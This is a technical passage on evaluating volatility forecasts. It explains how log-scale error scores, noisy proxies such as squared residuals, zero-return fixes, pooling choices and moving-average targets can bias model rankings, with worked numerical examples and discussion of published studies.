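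These benchmarks show how little of a score based on squared residuals reflects the forecast. If a forecaster is wrong by a factor of 1.65 every day, too high or too low with equal chance, the forecaster's own log errors are 0.5 in size and average zero, so they add 0.25 to the expected squared score. Against the squared residual, this raises the RMSFE by 2 percent, from √6.55 = 2.56 to √6.80 = 2.61. Against realised variance from 78 returns, it more than triples the RMSFE, from 0.16 to 0.53.

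Because log z² averages −1.27, a forecast set below the true variance can score better than a perfect forecast, so the perfect-forecast score is a benchmark rather than a lower limit.

### Zeros and near-zeros

If a share closes at the previous day's price, its return is zero, log 0 is minus infinity, and both scores are infinite regardless of the forecast. For a $20 share that trades in whole cents, the smallest possible price change is 0.05 percent. If its daily returns have a standard deviation of 1 percent, rounding alone should produce about five zero returns a year. Mattera and Otto mention that zeros have limited the use of log-ARCH models. In these models, the log of yesterday's squared return determines today's variance, so a zero spoils the next forecast as well as the score.

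Subtracting a predicted mean from the return removes the infinity but replaces it with an arbitrary number. If the standard deviation is 1 percent and the predicted mean return is 0.05 percent, an unchanged price gives a residual of −0.05 percent and a squared log error of 36, even if the variance forecast is perfect. With a predicted mean of 0.01 percent, the squared log error would be 85. Small errors in the mean hardly affect the average squared residual of daily returns, but when the price is nearly unchanged they can affect the log score more than the variance forecast does.

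The simplest fix is to replace each zero with a small constant c, but the score then depends on c. For a perfect forecast of h = 1 over 252 days, with one zero residual and every other day contributing its expected squared log error, the RMSFE is 2.62 with c = 10⁻⁴, 2.81 with c = 10⁻⁸ and 3.09 with c = 10⁻¹². A programmer might choose any of these values of c just to stop the code from failing.

A higher floor also limits the effect of near-zero squared residuals. Raising every squared residual below 0.01h to 0.01h reduces the perfect-forecast RMSFE under normality from 2.56 to 2.11. In practice h is unknown, so the evaluator has to decide what to base the floor on. Lakmini and Vidakovic show why one fixed floor for all series is a bad choice. They add the floor to the squared value before taking the log, which raises the average log by an amount that depends on the floor's size relative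 to the variance. Adding 0.01 raises the average log by 0.24 for a series with variance 1, but by 0.70 for a series with variance 0.1. A floor proportional to each series' variance raises the average log by the same amount for every series.

They also describe an older correction, which Wayne Fuller proposed for estimating variance models from near-zero returns. It replaces log ε² with

log(ε² + c·s²) − c·s²/(ε² + c·s²),

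where s² is the average squared residual of the series and c is 0.02. The second term removes most of the shift on ordinary days. In the five-day example the correction lowers the RMSFE from 2.27 to 2.01, and even if the first residual were exactly zero the score would be only 2.23. But s² is one number for the whole series, so on a day when h is a tenth of its average, the floor is 20 percent of h instead of 2 percent. Using the forecast ĥ in place of s² would adapt the floor to each day, but every model would then have a different target.

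Trimming, which means leaving out the quiet days, has the largest effect. Without its first day, the five-day example has an RMSFE of 1.06 and a MAFE of 0.90. Dropping all days with |z| below 0.1 reduces the perfect-forecast RMSFE from 2.56 to 1.73. It also moves the average of log z² from −1.27 to −0.81, which changes the forecast level that scores best. An evaluator who trims has to drop the same days for every model, because dropping each model's largest errors would score the models on different days.

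Two studies that handle small residuals differently can report very different scores for equally good forecasts, even though none of these repairs is wrong in itself. A paper that uses log scores should therefore report how many zeros there were and what replaced them.

### Pooling many series

Pollok observes that most measures of volatility forecast error do not specify how to combine errors across a large panel of forecasts. At least two methods exist for RMSFE, and they give different results. Meli Chrisko and Otto pool all the squared errors and take a single root, while Mattera and Otto compute an RMSFE for each of 29 stocks and average them.

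The root of the average mean squared error across series is at least as large as the average of the individual RMSFEs, and the gap widens as the series' errors become more unequal. Mattera and Otto's benchmark model had RMSFEs between 2.39 and 3.68 on individual stocks. For those two extremes, averaging the RMSFEs gives 3.03, while averaging the squared errors and then taking the root gives 3.10.

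Averaging RMSFEs across series can also rank models differently from taking the root of the average squared error. Suppose model A has an RMSFE of 2 on one series and 4 on another, while model B has 3.1 on both, and the series are equally weighted. Averaging the RMSFEs gives 3 for A and 3.1 for B, so A ranks first. If we average the squared errors before taking the root, A gets √10 ≈ 3.16 and B still gets 3.1, so B ranks first. MAFE has no root, so averaging within each series first gives the same result as averaging over all the days at once, provided every series has the same number of days.

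Series also differ in how noisy their proxies are. In the calculations above, a perfect forecast has an RMSFE of 2.56 for a share with normal innovations and 2.75 for one with t innovations, so a higher score for the second share doesn't necessarily mean its forecasts are worse. A share with many near-zero returns will score higher still. A high ratio of RMSFE to MAFE is a rough sign of such returns, because a few enormous log errors raise RMSFE more than MAFE. For a perfect forecast, the ratio is 1.46 with normal innovations and 1.42 with t innovations. For the worst of Mattera and Otto's benchmark scores, on Merck shares, it is 1.57.

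Mixing proxies makes the pooled score much less informative. Suppose an evaluator has half-hour returns for half the shares and only daily returns for the others, and the forecaster is again wrong by a factor of 1.65 every day. On the first group, the forecaster's RMSFE is 0.65, compared with 0.42 for a perfect forecast. Pooling both groups narrows the gap to 1.90 against 1.83.

Green and colleagues make losses comparable across series by dividing each loss by that of a baseline forecast for the same task. This removes differences in level between series, but it cannot recover differences in forecast accuracy that are obscured by noise in the proxy. If the baseline were perfect, the forecaster who is wrong by a factor of 1.65 would have a relative squared score of about 10.6 against realised variance from 78 returns, but 1.04 against squared residuals.

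## How squared residuals make log-scale scores favour forecasts that are too low

The forecast with the best expected log-scale score is lower than the true variance, by an amount that depends on which score is used and how noisy the proxy is.

### The forecast with the best expected score

Take a single day and treat everything known beforehand as fixed. The forecaster chooses ĥ, and the proxy h̃ is then a random draw. Write a for log ĥ. The expected squared log error is E[(a − log h̃)²], and its derivative with respect to a is 2(a − E[log h̃]). The derivative is zero when a equals the mean of log h̃, so the best forecast is

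ĥ = exp(E[log h̃]),

which is the geometric mean of the proxy. *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* (2025) gives the general rule: squared error on a scale transformed by a one-to-one function g favours g⁻¹(E[g(h̃)]). Without a transformation this is the ordinary mean, which equals h for any conditionally unbiased proxy.

Raising a slightly increases the absolute log error if log h̃ turns out below a and reduces it by the same amount if log h̃ turns out above. The expected score is therefore lowest when the two outcomes are equally likely, so the best a is the median of log h̃. Because taking logs preserves the order of the proxy's values, the best forecast is the median of the proxy itself. Absolute error on the variance scale has the same solution, so switching from it to MAFE does not remove the bias towards low forecasts.

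An unbiased proxy averages h, but its geometric mean is below h because the log curve is steeper below h than above it. More noise lowers the geometric mean further. If h is 1 and the proxy is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance, the mean is 1 and the geometric mean is 0.87. If the proxy is instead 0.1 or 1.9 with equal chance, the mean is still 1 but the geometric mean falls to 0.44.

The squared residual has geometric mean h·exp(E[log z²]). Under normality E[log z²] is −1.27, so a forecast of 0.28h has the best expected RMSFE. Half of all standard normal draws lie within 0.674 of zero, so the median squared residual is 0.674²h, or 0.45h, and a forecast of that size has the best expected MAFE.

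### Patton's optimal forecasts

Patton derived the best forecast for each of nine scores that earlier studies had used. The table gives some of the results as multiples of the true variance. The range and realised-variance columns assume normal returns with no drift and a constant variance within the day.

| Score | Squared return, normal | Squared return, t with 6 degrees of freedom | Adjusted squared range | Realised variance, m = 13 | Realised variance, m = 78 |
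|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared log error | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Absolute log error | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Absolute error | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Squared error of standard deviations | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Squared proportional error, (h̃/ĥ − 1)² | 3.00 | 6.00 | 1.41 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| Squared error | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

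The realised-variance figures for squared log error come from a curve that Patton fitted to simulations. The exact digamma formula gives 0.92 and 0.99, which are too close to the fitted values for the difference to matter here.

Five-minute returns remove nearly all of the distortion in this simple setting, but they may not do so in real markets. Patton reports that in simulations with Kevin Sheppard, the biases were much larger when two separate random factors drove the volatility. Where only daily closing prices exist, the full distortion remains.

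With squared returns, the forecast that scores best ranges from about a quarter of the true variance to three times it, depending on the score, if returns are normally distributed. Fat tails widen the range. Patton uses this to explain why so many studies that compared the same forecasts under several scores found a different winner under each. A model that tends to forecast too high will do well on squared proportional error and badly on RMSFE, however well it tracks changes in the variance.

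The direction of the bias depends on how the slope of the loss with respect to the forecast ĥ changes with the proxy h̃. For squared log error, this slope is 2(log ĥ − log h̃)/ĥ. When ĥ equals the true variance h, a proxy value below h raises the slope by more than an equally distant value above h lowers it. Noise therefore makes the average slope positive at the truth, so a slightly lower forecast would score better. For squared proportional error, the slope curves in the opposite direction as the proxy changes, so that score favours high forecasts. For squared error, the slope is linear in h̃, so noise in an unbiased proxy cancels out on average.

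Squared log error suits someone whose losses grow with the squared log gap between forecast and squared return, and that person should want a forecast of 0.28h. As Patton points out, they are interested in something other than the conditional variance. Statisticians also match scores to the quantities being forecast. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) describes squared error as "strictly consistent" for the mean, meaning that only the mean has the lowest expected score. The problem arises when researchers want the best forecast of h but choose a score whose expected value is lowest at a different forecast.

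### Four forecasts of a variance of 1

The following calculation shows how bad a winning forecast can be. Let the true variance be 1 every day, let the innovations be normal, and let four forecasters issue the constants 1, 0.5, 2 and 0.1. Write b = log ĥ − log h for a forecast's own log error, as opposed to its error against the proxy. The error against the squared residual is b − log z², which has mean b + 1.27 and variance 4.93. The expected squared log error is therefore

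4.93 + (b + 1.27)².

The first term is noise that no forecaster can avoid. The second is the squared distance of b from −1.27, whereas a fair score would measure b's distance from zero.

| Forecast | Own log error, b | Distance of b from −1.27 | Expected RMSFE | Expected MAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0 | 1.27 | 2.56 | 1.76 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.58 | 2.30 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.96 | 2.96 | 2.13 |
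| 0.1 | −2.30 | 1.03 | 2.45 | 2.04 |

RMSFE ranks the correct forecast third, behind a forecast of 0.1, which is a tenth of the true variance. If a bank used the forecast of 0.1 to set a limit that losses should exceed on one day in 100, losses would exceed it on 23.

MAFE also gives 0.5 a better score than the truth, 1, but it gives 0.1 a worse score than the truth, because 0.1 is much further than 1 from the median, 0.45, on the log scale. This is an advantage of MAFE over RMSFE with squared residuals.

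A constant forecast has a lower RMSFE than the true variance whenever b lies between −2.54 and 0. Since e^2.54 is about 12.7, the forecast can be too low by a factor of up to about 12.7 and still score better. For MAFE the limit is about 5.1, which I found by numerical integration.

If the innovations follow a Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom, the RMSFE limit rises to 20. The limit is lower with better proxies: 1.40 for the adjusted range, 1.17 for thirteen half-hour returns and 1.03 for 78 five-minute returns.

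A longer test makes the wrong ranking more likely. Over 252 independent days, the forecast of 0.5 would have a lower RMSFE than the true variance almost every time, and the forecast of 0.1 would have a lower one about four times in five.

### When the ranking survives

Real forecasts vary from day to day, and so does b. If z is independent of the past, it is also independent of b, and the expected squared log error averaged over days becomes

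4.93 + Var(b) + (mean of b + 1.27)².

Against the true variance, the mean squared log error would be Var(b) + (mean of b)². If two forecasts have the same average log error, their scores differ only through Var(b), so both formulas rank them in the same order. RMSFE against squared residuals then gives a noisy but fair comparison of how closely the models follow the movements of the variance.

This is the best defence of published log-scale rankings, and it applies whenever the competing models have nearly the same level. But even a small difference in level matters. The earlier forecaster who is wrong by a factor of 1.65 every day adds 0.25 to the expected squared score. If the same forecaster also cuts every forecast by 10 percent, the mean of b falls to −0.105 and the last term falls from 1.61 to 1.36. The total is then 6.54, against 6.55 for a perfect forecast. A 10 percent understatement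 is therefore enough to offset daily errors of a factor of 1.65, and halving every forecast would offset errors of a factor of 3.1.

The innovations also need to be independent of the variance. If their tails are fatter in turbulent periods, log z² averages less than −1.27 at those times, and forecasts that are too low score better just when the variance is high. The score can then rank two models with the same average log error in the wrong order.

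### Re-centring the proxy

The obvious reply to this criticism is to correct the target by adding 1.27 to log ε², which is the same as multiplying every squared residual by 3.56. Under normality, the corrected target equals log h on average. The four forecasts then have expected RMSFEs of 2.22 for the true variance, 2.33 for both 0.5 and 2, and 3.20 for 0.1. The correction puts the forecasts in the right order but does not remove the noise.

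MAFE needs a different constant because it depends on the median. The log of 0.45 is −0.79, so the evaluator should add 0.79. Adding 1.27 would make MAFE favour forecasts 62 percent above the truth.

The constants also depend on the distribution of z. If z has a t distribution with six degrees of freedom and the evaluator assumes normality, RMSFE still favours a forecast about 20 percent too low. Patton notes that such a correction generally requires an assumption about the whole distribution of returns when squared returns are used, but milder assumptions are enough with realised variance. Any floor or trimming rule for small residuals also changes the constants.

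An evaluator can estimate the mean of log z² instead of assuming it, using a method from log-GARCH models, which extend log-ARCH models with the logs of past variances. Regression methods applied to log ε² estimate all the coefficients correctly except the constant, which absorbs part of the mean of log z². Sucarrat, Grønneberg and Escribano (2016), in *Estimation and inference in univariate and multivariate log-GARCH-X models*, recover the missing number from the regression's residuals, û. Each û estimates log z² minus its mean, so exp(û) estimates z² divided by exp(E[log z²]). Since z² averages 1, it follows that

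E[log z²] ≈ −log(average of exp(û)).

The average of exp(û) is the smearing estimate, which Naihua Duan proposed in 1983 for models of a logged variable. Mattera and Otto use it in their benchmark log-ARCH forecasts.

In simulations by Sucarrat and colleagues, estimates averaged −1.27 with normal innovations, in samples of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 observations. With t innovations, the averages were between −1.38 and −1.39. The method therefore adjusts for fat tails without requiring the distribution to be specified. For normal innovations, their variance formula gives a standard error of 1.71/√T. This is 0.11 for a year of daily data, which is enough to estimate the level only to within about 11 percent either way.

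Taking the innovations from one of the competing forecasts also causes difficulty, because errors in that forecast look like fat tails. If its log errors are +0.5 and −0.5 with equal chance and z is normal, the smearing method gives −1.39 instead of −1.27. Using one constant for all models gives them a common target, but a poor reference forecast will put that target too high.

### What re-centring assumes and hides

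A single constant works only if the shape of the innovation distribution is stable. *A Debiased Machine Learning Single-Imputation Framework for Item Nonresponse in Surveys* (2026) makes this point about filling in missing survey answers, where the size of the residuals also has to be predicted. If the right smearing factor varies with the predictors, a single factor can leave a persistent error, even when the logged residuals have constant variance.

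Suppose z is normal on half the days and has a t distribution with six degrees of freedom on the rest, and past information reveals which kind of day is coming. The right factors are 3.56 for the normal days and 4.48 for the others. If a model correctly predicts the mean of log ε² for each kind of day, smearing will multiply all its forecasts by about 4.02. The resulting forecasts will be 13 percent too high on the normal days and 10 percent too low on the others, however long the sample.

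Some evaluators might prefer to subtract each model's own average log error instead of estimating a common constant. This leaves 4.93 + Var(b), so it ranks models by how closely they follow changes in the variance. But it also removes every error in level, so the forecasts 1, 0.5, 2 and 0.1 would all score 2.22. The bank whose limits fail on 23 days in a hundred would not learn from the comparison that its forecasts are too low.

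Level errors can account for much of the difference between real models. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compares 17 models on 50 assets, including large networks pre-trained on many kinds of series. It adjusts each forecast with a straight line fitted to that model's earlier forecasts and outcomes, then scores the results with QLIKE. At a one-day horizon, the adjustment barely changed the established econometric models but improved several of the pre-trained ones, whose losses came mostly from errors of level and scale. Centring each model separately would have hidden the level errors.

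It would also have corrected the models in a way that users could not have at the time, because the average error over the test period is known only afterwards. Corrections based on past data can make forecasts worse. At a horizon of 22 days, the straight-line adjustment raised every model's QLIKE, for example from 0.545 to 0.798 for one standard model of log realised variance. The paper attributes this to error in the estimated coefficients, which outweighed the bias the adjustment removed.

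A sensible compromise is to report a centred log score and, separately, each model's level, for example as the average of ε²/ĥ. This average is 1 for a correct forecast and 10 for a forecast of 0.1h.

### Turning a log forecast back into a variance

Many models forecast the log directly. A model trained by least squares on log h̃ estimates E[log h̃], and exponentiating that estimate gives the geometric mean of h̃, which is too low as a forecast of h. With squared residuals and normal innovations, an otherwise perfect model would forecast 0.28h.

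If the errors on the log scale are normal with variance σ², multiplying by exp(σ²/2) corrects the forecast exactly. *GNAR-HARX Models for Realised Volatility* (2025) uses this formula for log realised variance. With σ² = 0.25, it raises forecasts by 13 percent. The formula gives far too large a correction for squared residuals, because log z² is far from normal, with a long tail of very low values. With σ² = 4.93, it gives a factor of 11.8 instead of the correct 3.56. Smearing avoids the problem because it does not assume normality.

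Appiah, Trindade and Rachev (2026), in *Estimation History and Retransformation in Machine-Learning Range-Variance Forecasting*, measured the correction's effect in practice. They forecast the average variance over the next five trading days for 16 exchange-traded funds and trusts and five American shares, from January 2020 to October 2026. Their target was a range-based measure calculated from each day's open, high, low and closing prices. They trained linear regressions and boosted decision trees on the log of this measure, then compared plain exponentiation with smearing. The smearing factor was the average of exp(log forecast error) over up to 504 past forecasts whose outcomes were already known.

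The median factor was between 1.16 and 1.28, depending on the model and the training period. By that estimate, the uncorrected forecasts were typically 14 to 22 percent too low. The table gives average QLIKE for the models with 18 predictors, where lower is better. (The values are negative because the paper omits terms that do not depend on the forecast.)

| Training data | Model | Plain exponentiation | Smearing |
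|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 1,008 days | Linear regression | −3.1759 | −3.1967 |
| Latest 1,008 days | Boosted trees | −3.0712 | −3.1089 |
| All since 2004 | Linear regression | −3.1962 | −3.2065 |
| All since 2004 | Boosted trees | −3.1849 | −3.1937 |

Smearing improved all four, and the regression stayed ahead of the trees throughout. The gains are less dependable than they look in the table. For the trees trained on all the data, the improvement of 0.0088 was not significant at the 5 percent level after adjustment for multiple tests. In an earlier sample from 2014 to 2017, smearing made the same kind of model significantly worse, by 0.0092.

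One day in the pandemic crash shows the limits of smearing, which multiplies forecasts by a factor based on past errors. On 12 March 2020, the regression trained on the latest 1,008 days predicted an annualised variance of 3.49 for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The outcome was 0.76, so smearing increased the error by raising the forecast to 5.04. The corresponding trees predicted 0.038, and smearing raised this only to 0.058, still far below the outcome.

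Appiah and colleagues also tried a similar multiplier on GARCH forecasts, which already predict the variance itself and need no conversion from logs. The multiplier made QLIKE worse in all four versions they tested. Another way to avoid the problem is to train the model directly on QLIKE. Their regression trained that way on all the data scored −3.2070, almost the same as the smeared regression.

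A log-scale score would penalise these corrections. If a log forecast has no average error against the log proxy, multiplying the variance forecast by 1.2 adds (log 1.2)², or 0.033, to its expected squared log error. With squared residuals the penalty is far larger. An otherwise perfect log-ARCH forecast has an expected RMSFE of 2.22 without the correction and 2.56 with it, so the score can rank an uncorrected model above a corrected one.

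Green and colleagues scored log forecasts of realised variance under both squared log error and QLIKE, exponentiating the forecasts without a correction before computing QLIKE. The methods with the largest gains in squared log error did not reliably improve QLIKE. They attribute this to QLIKE's heavy penalty for severe underprediction. The missing correction may also have contributed, though probably not much. If log errors are normal with mean zero and variance 0.5, omitting it raises expected QLIKE from 0.25 to 0.28.

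## What goes wrong when a moving average is the target

Re-centring corrects the bias of a log score but leaves the noise of the squared residual in place. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) removes most of that noise by blending each day's squared residual with earlier ones:

EWMAₜ = 0.94 · EWMAₜ₋₁ + 0.06 · εₜ².

With a decay factor of 0.94, the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives today's squared residual a weight of 0.06, yesterday's 0.0564, and each earlier one 6 percent less than the one after it. The weights halve every log 0.5 / log 0.94 ≈ 11.2 days. When the variance is constant, the EWMA is about as precise as a plain average of (1 + 0.94)/(1 − 0.94) ≈ 32 squared residuals.

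J.P. Morgan popularised this average in 1996 through RiskMetrics, its system for measuring market risk, which used the EWMA at the close of one day as the variance forecast for the next. J.P. Morgan recommended a decay factor of 0.94 for daily forecasts and 0.97 for monthly ones because these values gave the smallest average squared errors across many series. Later researchers who tried several other criteria found the recommended values too high. The Python package arch still defaults to 0.94, again in a model that forecasts variance.

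When the EWMA is the target, it includes the residual of the day being evaluated. Scoring Tuesday's forecast against Tuesday's EWMA therefore means comparing it with the forecast for Wednesday that RiskMetrics would have issued on Tuesday evening.

### The appeal of a smooth target

If the variance is constant and the residuals are normal, the EWMA has an error variance of 2h²/32, or 0.06h², compared with 2h² for a single squared residual. Its error variance is less than half that of realised variance from thirteen half-hour returns, and it needs only daily data. A day with an unchanged price lowers the EWMA by only 6 percent, so zeros cause no trouble either.

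The same forecast also scores far better against an EWMA than against the squared residual. If we treat the EWMA as an average of 32 independent squared residuals, a perfect forecast of a constant variance has an expected RMSFE of about 0.25 against it, compared with 2.56 against the squared residual. In the wind-speed study by Meli Chrisko and Otto, plain GARCH(1,1) at 10 metres scored 0.54 against the EWMA and 3.10 against the squared residual.

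Using the EWMA as the target also almost removes the bias towards low forecasts. For the same four constant forecasts of a variance of 1, the expected RMSFE against the EWMA is 0.25 for the correct forecast of 1, 0.71 for 0.5, 0.77 for 2 and 2.29 for 0.1. Against the squared residual, the forecast of 0.1 scored better than the correct one.

### Most of the target is known beforehand

All this precision comes from old data. Before the forecast day begins, yesterday's EWMA is already fixed, and only the new squared residual is uncertain. Its expected value is h, so the expected target given the past is

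0.94 · EWMAₜ₋₁ + 0.06 · hₜ.

The proxy's conditional expectation differs from hₜ by 0.94 · (EWMAₜ₋₁ − hₜ). The proxy is therefore conditionally biased whenever yesterday's EWMA differs from today's true variance, and the bias is 94 percent of that difference.

Suppose that yesterday's EWMA is 1 and the variance jumps to 2. The expected target is then 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 2 = 1.06. The correct forecast of 2 misses this target by log(2/1.06) = 0.63, while a forecast that stays at 1 misses it by log 1.06 = 0.06. If we also account for the randomness of the day's residual, assuming it is normal, the expected RMSFEs are 0.66 and 0.15, so the correct forecast's error is more than four times as large.

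The error also persists. If the variance rises from 1 to 2 and stays there, the expected EWMA k days into the new regime is 2 − 0.94ᵏ, which is closer to 1 than to 2 on the log scale for the first eight days. After a fall from 1 to 0.5, the old forecast stays closer to the expected EWMA than the correct one for fourteen days. A model that quickly recognises the end of a storm or a panic can therefore score worse than one that keeps the old forecast for almost three trading weeks.

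The usual check on a proxy's level, comparing its average with that of the squared residual, would miss this bias because the EWMA and the squared residual have nearly equal averages over a long sample. The bias shows up only when the evaluator groups the days, for example by looking separately at those when a good forecast was well above the previous day's EWMA. On those days the squared residual should exceed the EWMA on average.

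The starting value can add a further bias. If the evaluator starts the recursion on the first day of the test, the starting value still makes up 27 percent of the target after 21 days. Starting the recursion in the training period avoids this.

### The score of yesterday's EWMA

A forecaster can get a low score against this target by repeating yesterday's EWMA. The log error is then log(EWMAₜ/EWMAₜ₋₁). If h equals yesterday's EWMA and the innovations z are normal, this error is log(0.94 + 0.06·z²), and numerical integration gives an RMSFE of 0.077 and a MAFE of 0.056.

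So in the same constant-variance setting, yesterday's EWMA has an RMSFE of about 0.08, while the true variance has an RMSFE of 0.25. The EWMA's score is low because the average moves so little in a day. Yesterday's EWMA is still typically wrong by about a quarter as an estimate of h.

The comparison can also be made when the variance moves. Take the GARCH(1,1) process with the constants used earlier (0.05, 0.10 and 0.85) and let the innovations be normal. Write g for yesterday's EWMA minus h, and ν for the unpredictable part of the squared residual, ε² − h. Then

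- the target minus the true variance is 0.94·g + 0.06·ν;
- the target minus yesterday's EWMA is −0.06·g + 0.06·ν.

The two recursions imply that g has mean zero and variance 0.057, and ν has variance 2.516. Since g and ν are uncorrelated, the expected squared error is 0.94² × 0.057 + 0.06² × 2.516 = 0.059 for the true variance and 0.06² × (0.057 + 2.516) = 0.009 for yesterday's EWMA. The table also includes the other targets and a forecaster who always issues the long-run average.

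| Forecast | Squared error against h | Against ε² | Against the EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| True variance | 0 | 2.516 | 0.059 |
| Yesterday's EWMA | 0.057 | 2.573 | 0.009 |
| Long-run average | 0.258 | 2.774 | 0.356 |

Scoring against the squared residual adds 2.516 to every entry in the first column and doesn't change the ranking of the forecasts. Scoring against the EWMA ranks a copy of the EWMA first, with less than a sixth of the error that the true variance gets as a forecast.

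These figures already use squared error, which ranks forecasts correctly with any conditionally unbiased proxy, so a different loss function would not fix the problem. Under squared error or QLIKE, the best forecast is the expected target, 0.94 times yesterday's EWMA plus 0.06·h. Under MAFE it is the median of the target, which for normal innovations is 0.94 times yesterday's EWMA plus 0.027·h. Changing the loss changes only the coefficient on h and leaves the 0.94 weight on yesterday's EWMA. Formal tests cannot help either, because the guarantee in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* covers only conditionally unbiased proxies.

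An evaluator could subtract the known part from the target and divide by 0.06:

(EWMAₜ − 0.94 · EWMAₜ₋₁) / 0.06 = εₜ².

This removes the bias but gives back the squared residual with all its noise. The EWMA therefore contains no more information about the forecast day than the squared residual does.

The score measures how closely a forecast resembles the moving average. A GARCH(1,1) model with ω = 0, α = 0.06 and β = 0.94 produces exactly the EWMA forecast, so models with similar coefficients start with an advantage. Models that draw on other information are at a disadvantage. Suppose strong gusts at a neighbouring station correctly signal that tomorrow's variance will double here. A model that uses this signal moves its forecast away from yesterday's EWMA, and its score suffers because the target hardly changes. Meli Chrisko and Otto suggest that, in their own results, the smoothing in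 the EWMA reduces the impact of spatial interactions and favours simpler time-series models.

### Rolling windows

A rolling average gives equal weight to the last n days, so (n − 1)/n of it is known in advance. Meli Chrisko and colleagues describe the standard deviation of returns over a rolling window as a common workaround for the unobserved variance. The table repeats the earlier example, with a recent average of 1 and a true variance of 2, for several window lengths. The misses are measured from the expected target.

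| Target | Share known beforehand | Expected target | Log miss of the correct forecast, 2 | Log miss of the stale forecast, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared residual | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 5-day average | 80% | 1.20 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| EWMA, λ = 0.94 | 94% | 1.06 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| 21-day average | 95% | 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 252-day average | 99.6% | 1.004 | 0.69 | 0.004 |

The five-day average, which Meli Chrisko and Otto use as an extra check, drops old data completely within a week. But it is much noisier than the EWMA, and a forecaster can exploit the noise because four of the five squared residuals are already known when the forecast is made. With a constant variance of 1 and normal residuals, the correct forecast of 1 has an expected squared error of 2/5 = 0.40 against this target. A forecast of 0.2 plus four fifths of the average squared residual over the last four days has an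 expected squared error of only 2/25 = 0.08.

Meli Chrisko and Otto also report a version built from absolute residuals, chosen because it is less sensitive to extreme observations. It averages the absolute residuals over five days and squares the result. This target has the same four-day memory, and its level is wrong as well. For normal innovations the average of |z| is √(2/π), or 0.80, whose square is 0.64. Over five days the sampling noise in the average raises the expected square to

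0.64 + (1 − 0.64)/5 = 0.71.

With normal innovations and a five-day window, the target therefore averages 0.71h even when the variance is constant. Longer windows lower this towards 0.64h, and Student's t innovations with six degrees of freedom lower the five-day figure to 0.65h. Dividing by 0.71 would correct the level under normality, but it would not remove the memory that the moving average introduces.

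### A target with a year's memory

Lis, Ślepaczuk and Sakowski (2026), in *Information Flow and Market Risk*, use a far smoother target. They ask whether the tone of financial news, measured by a transformer language model, improves volatility forecasts for eleven large American stocks. Their target starts from the Yang–Zhang estimator, which combines overnight returns, open-to-close returns, and each day's high and low. They calculate it over the latest 252 sessions, average the estimates for the next 1, 5 or 22 days, and take the square root.

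The forecasts use data up to the day before the forecast date, so the one-day target includes only two later sessions, and about 99 percent of it is known in advance. The estimates behind the 22-day target include 12.5 later sessions on average, so about 95 percent of that target is also known in advance.

Because so much of the moving average is already known when the forecast is made, repeating the last available value should be hard to beat, and it had the lowest average QLIKE at all three horizons. For one day ahead it scored 0.000286, against 0.000292 for a regression on past volatility and trading volume, and 0.000446 for the same regression with news variables. A QLIKE of 0.000286 corresponds to a typical error of about 2.4 percent in the variance. Against realised variance from 78 five-minute returns, even a perfect forecast should score about 0.013 on average, which is about 45 times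 as high.

Repeating the last value beat the regression in only 13 of the 33 combinations of stock and horizon, and three stocks produced nearly all of its large average advantage at 22 days. Repetition is a strong competitor because the moving average is smooth, but a regression that puts nearly all its weight on the last value can match it.

Adding news lowered the regression's QLIKE in only two of the 33 combinations. Because the target is a year-long average, this result provides little evidence about whether news helps forecast tomorrow's variance. If news correctly signalled that tomorrow's variance would be double its recent average, the one-day target would rise by only about 0.2 percent. Lis and colleagues acknowledge that the target is highly persistent because of its known historical part, and warn that the theory behind QLIKE does not prove that the target is an unbiased proxy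 for the next session's variance.

### Averaging forwards

The remedy for a target that looks backwards is to start the average on the forecast day. In *Volatility prediction comparison via robust volatility proxies*, Wang, An and Zhu use the forward EWMA

h̃ₜ = w₀·εₜ² + w₁·εₜ₊₁² + … + wₘ·εₜ₊ₘ²,

where each weight is λ times the one before and the weights add up to 1. None of these residuals is known when the forecaster commits, so nobody can score well by copying the target.

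For their test on daily Bitcoin returns from 2019 and 2020, they set the half-life to 7 days and let the window run for 14 days beyond the forecast day. The forecast day then has a weight of 12 percent. Their formula for the effective sample is

(1 + λ)(1 − λᵐ⁺¹) / [(1 − λ)(1 + λᵐ⁺¹)],

which gives 12.75 days for these settings. (The paper's figure of 24.87 fits a 14-day half-life.) While the variance is constant, such a target is about as precise as realised variance from thirteen half-hour returns. The price is delay, since the evaluator has to wait two weeks to score a forecast and cannot score the last days of the sample at all.

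The forward EWMA estimates the average variance over the coming weeks, which equals today's variance only if the variance is not expected to change. In the GARCH process above, the variance drifts back towards its long-run level of 1. With the Bitcoin settings, the expected target is 1 + 0.78·(h − 1). When h is 2, the expected target is 1.78, so the correct forecast misses by 0.12 in logs. With the backward EWMA, the miss was 0.63 after the jump.

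With that improvement, the true variance now has a lower expected squared error than yesterday's EWMA in this process, by 0.066. But a forecast that moves only 78 percent as far from the long-run level as the true variance does would have an error lower by a further 0.012. The forward target therefore favours forecasts that stay somewhat too close to the long-run level.

A shorter window reduces this bias but makes the target noisier. With a half-life of two days and a window that runs four days beyond the forecast day, the expected target for h = 2 rises to 1.94, but the effective sample falls to about four days. Any window that extends beyond the forecast day understates a one-day rise in variance. If a scheduled announcement raises the variance from 1 to 2 for one day, the expected target with the Bitcoin settings is 1.12, so a forecaster who knew the calendar and correctly predicted 2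 would look badly wrong.

Wang, An and Zhu measure this bias as the gap between the weighted average of future variances and today's variance. Their bound on the error in comparing two forecasts includes the average of these gaps, each weighted according to how the forecasts differ that day. More data will not remove this term if the gaps tend to be positive when one model forecasts higher than the other and negative when it forecasts lower. The gaps can therefore distort the ranking even if they average zero over the whole test.

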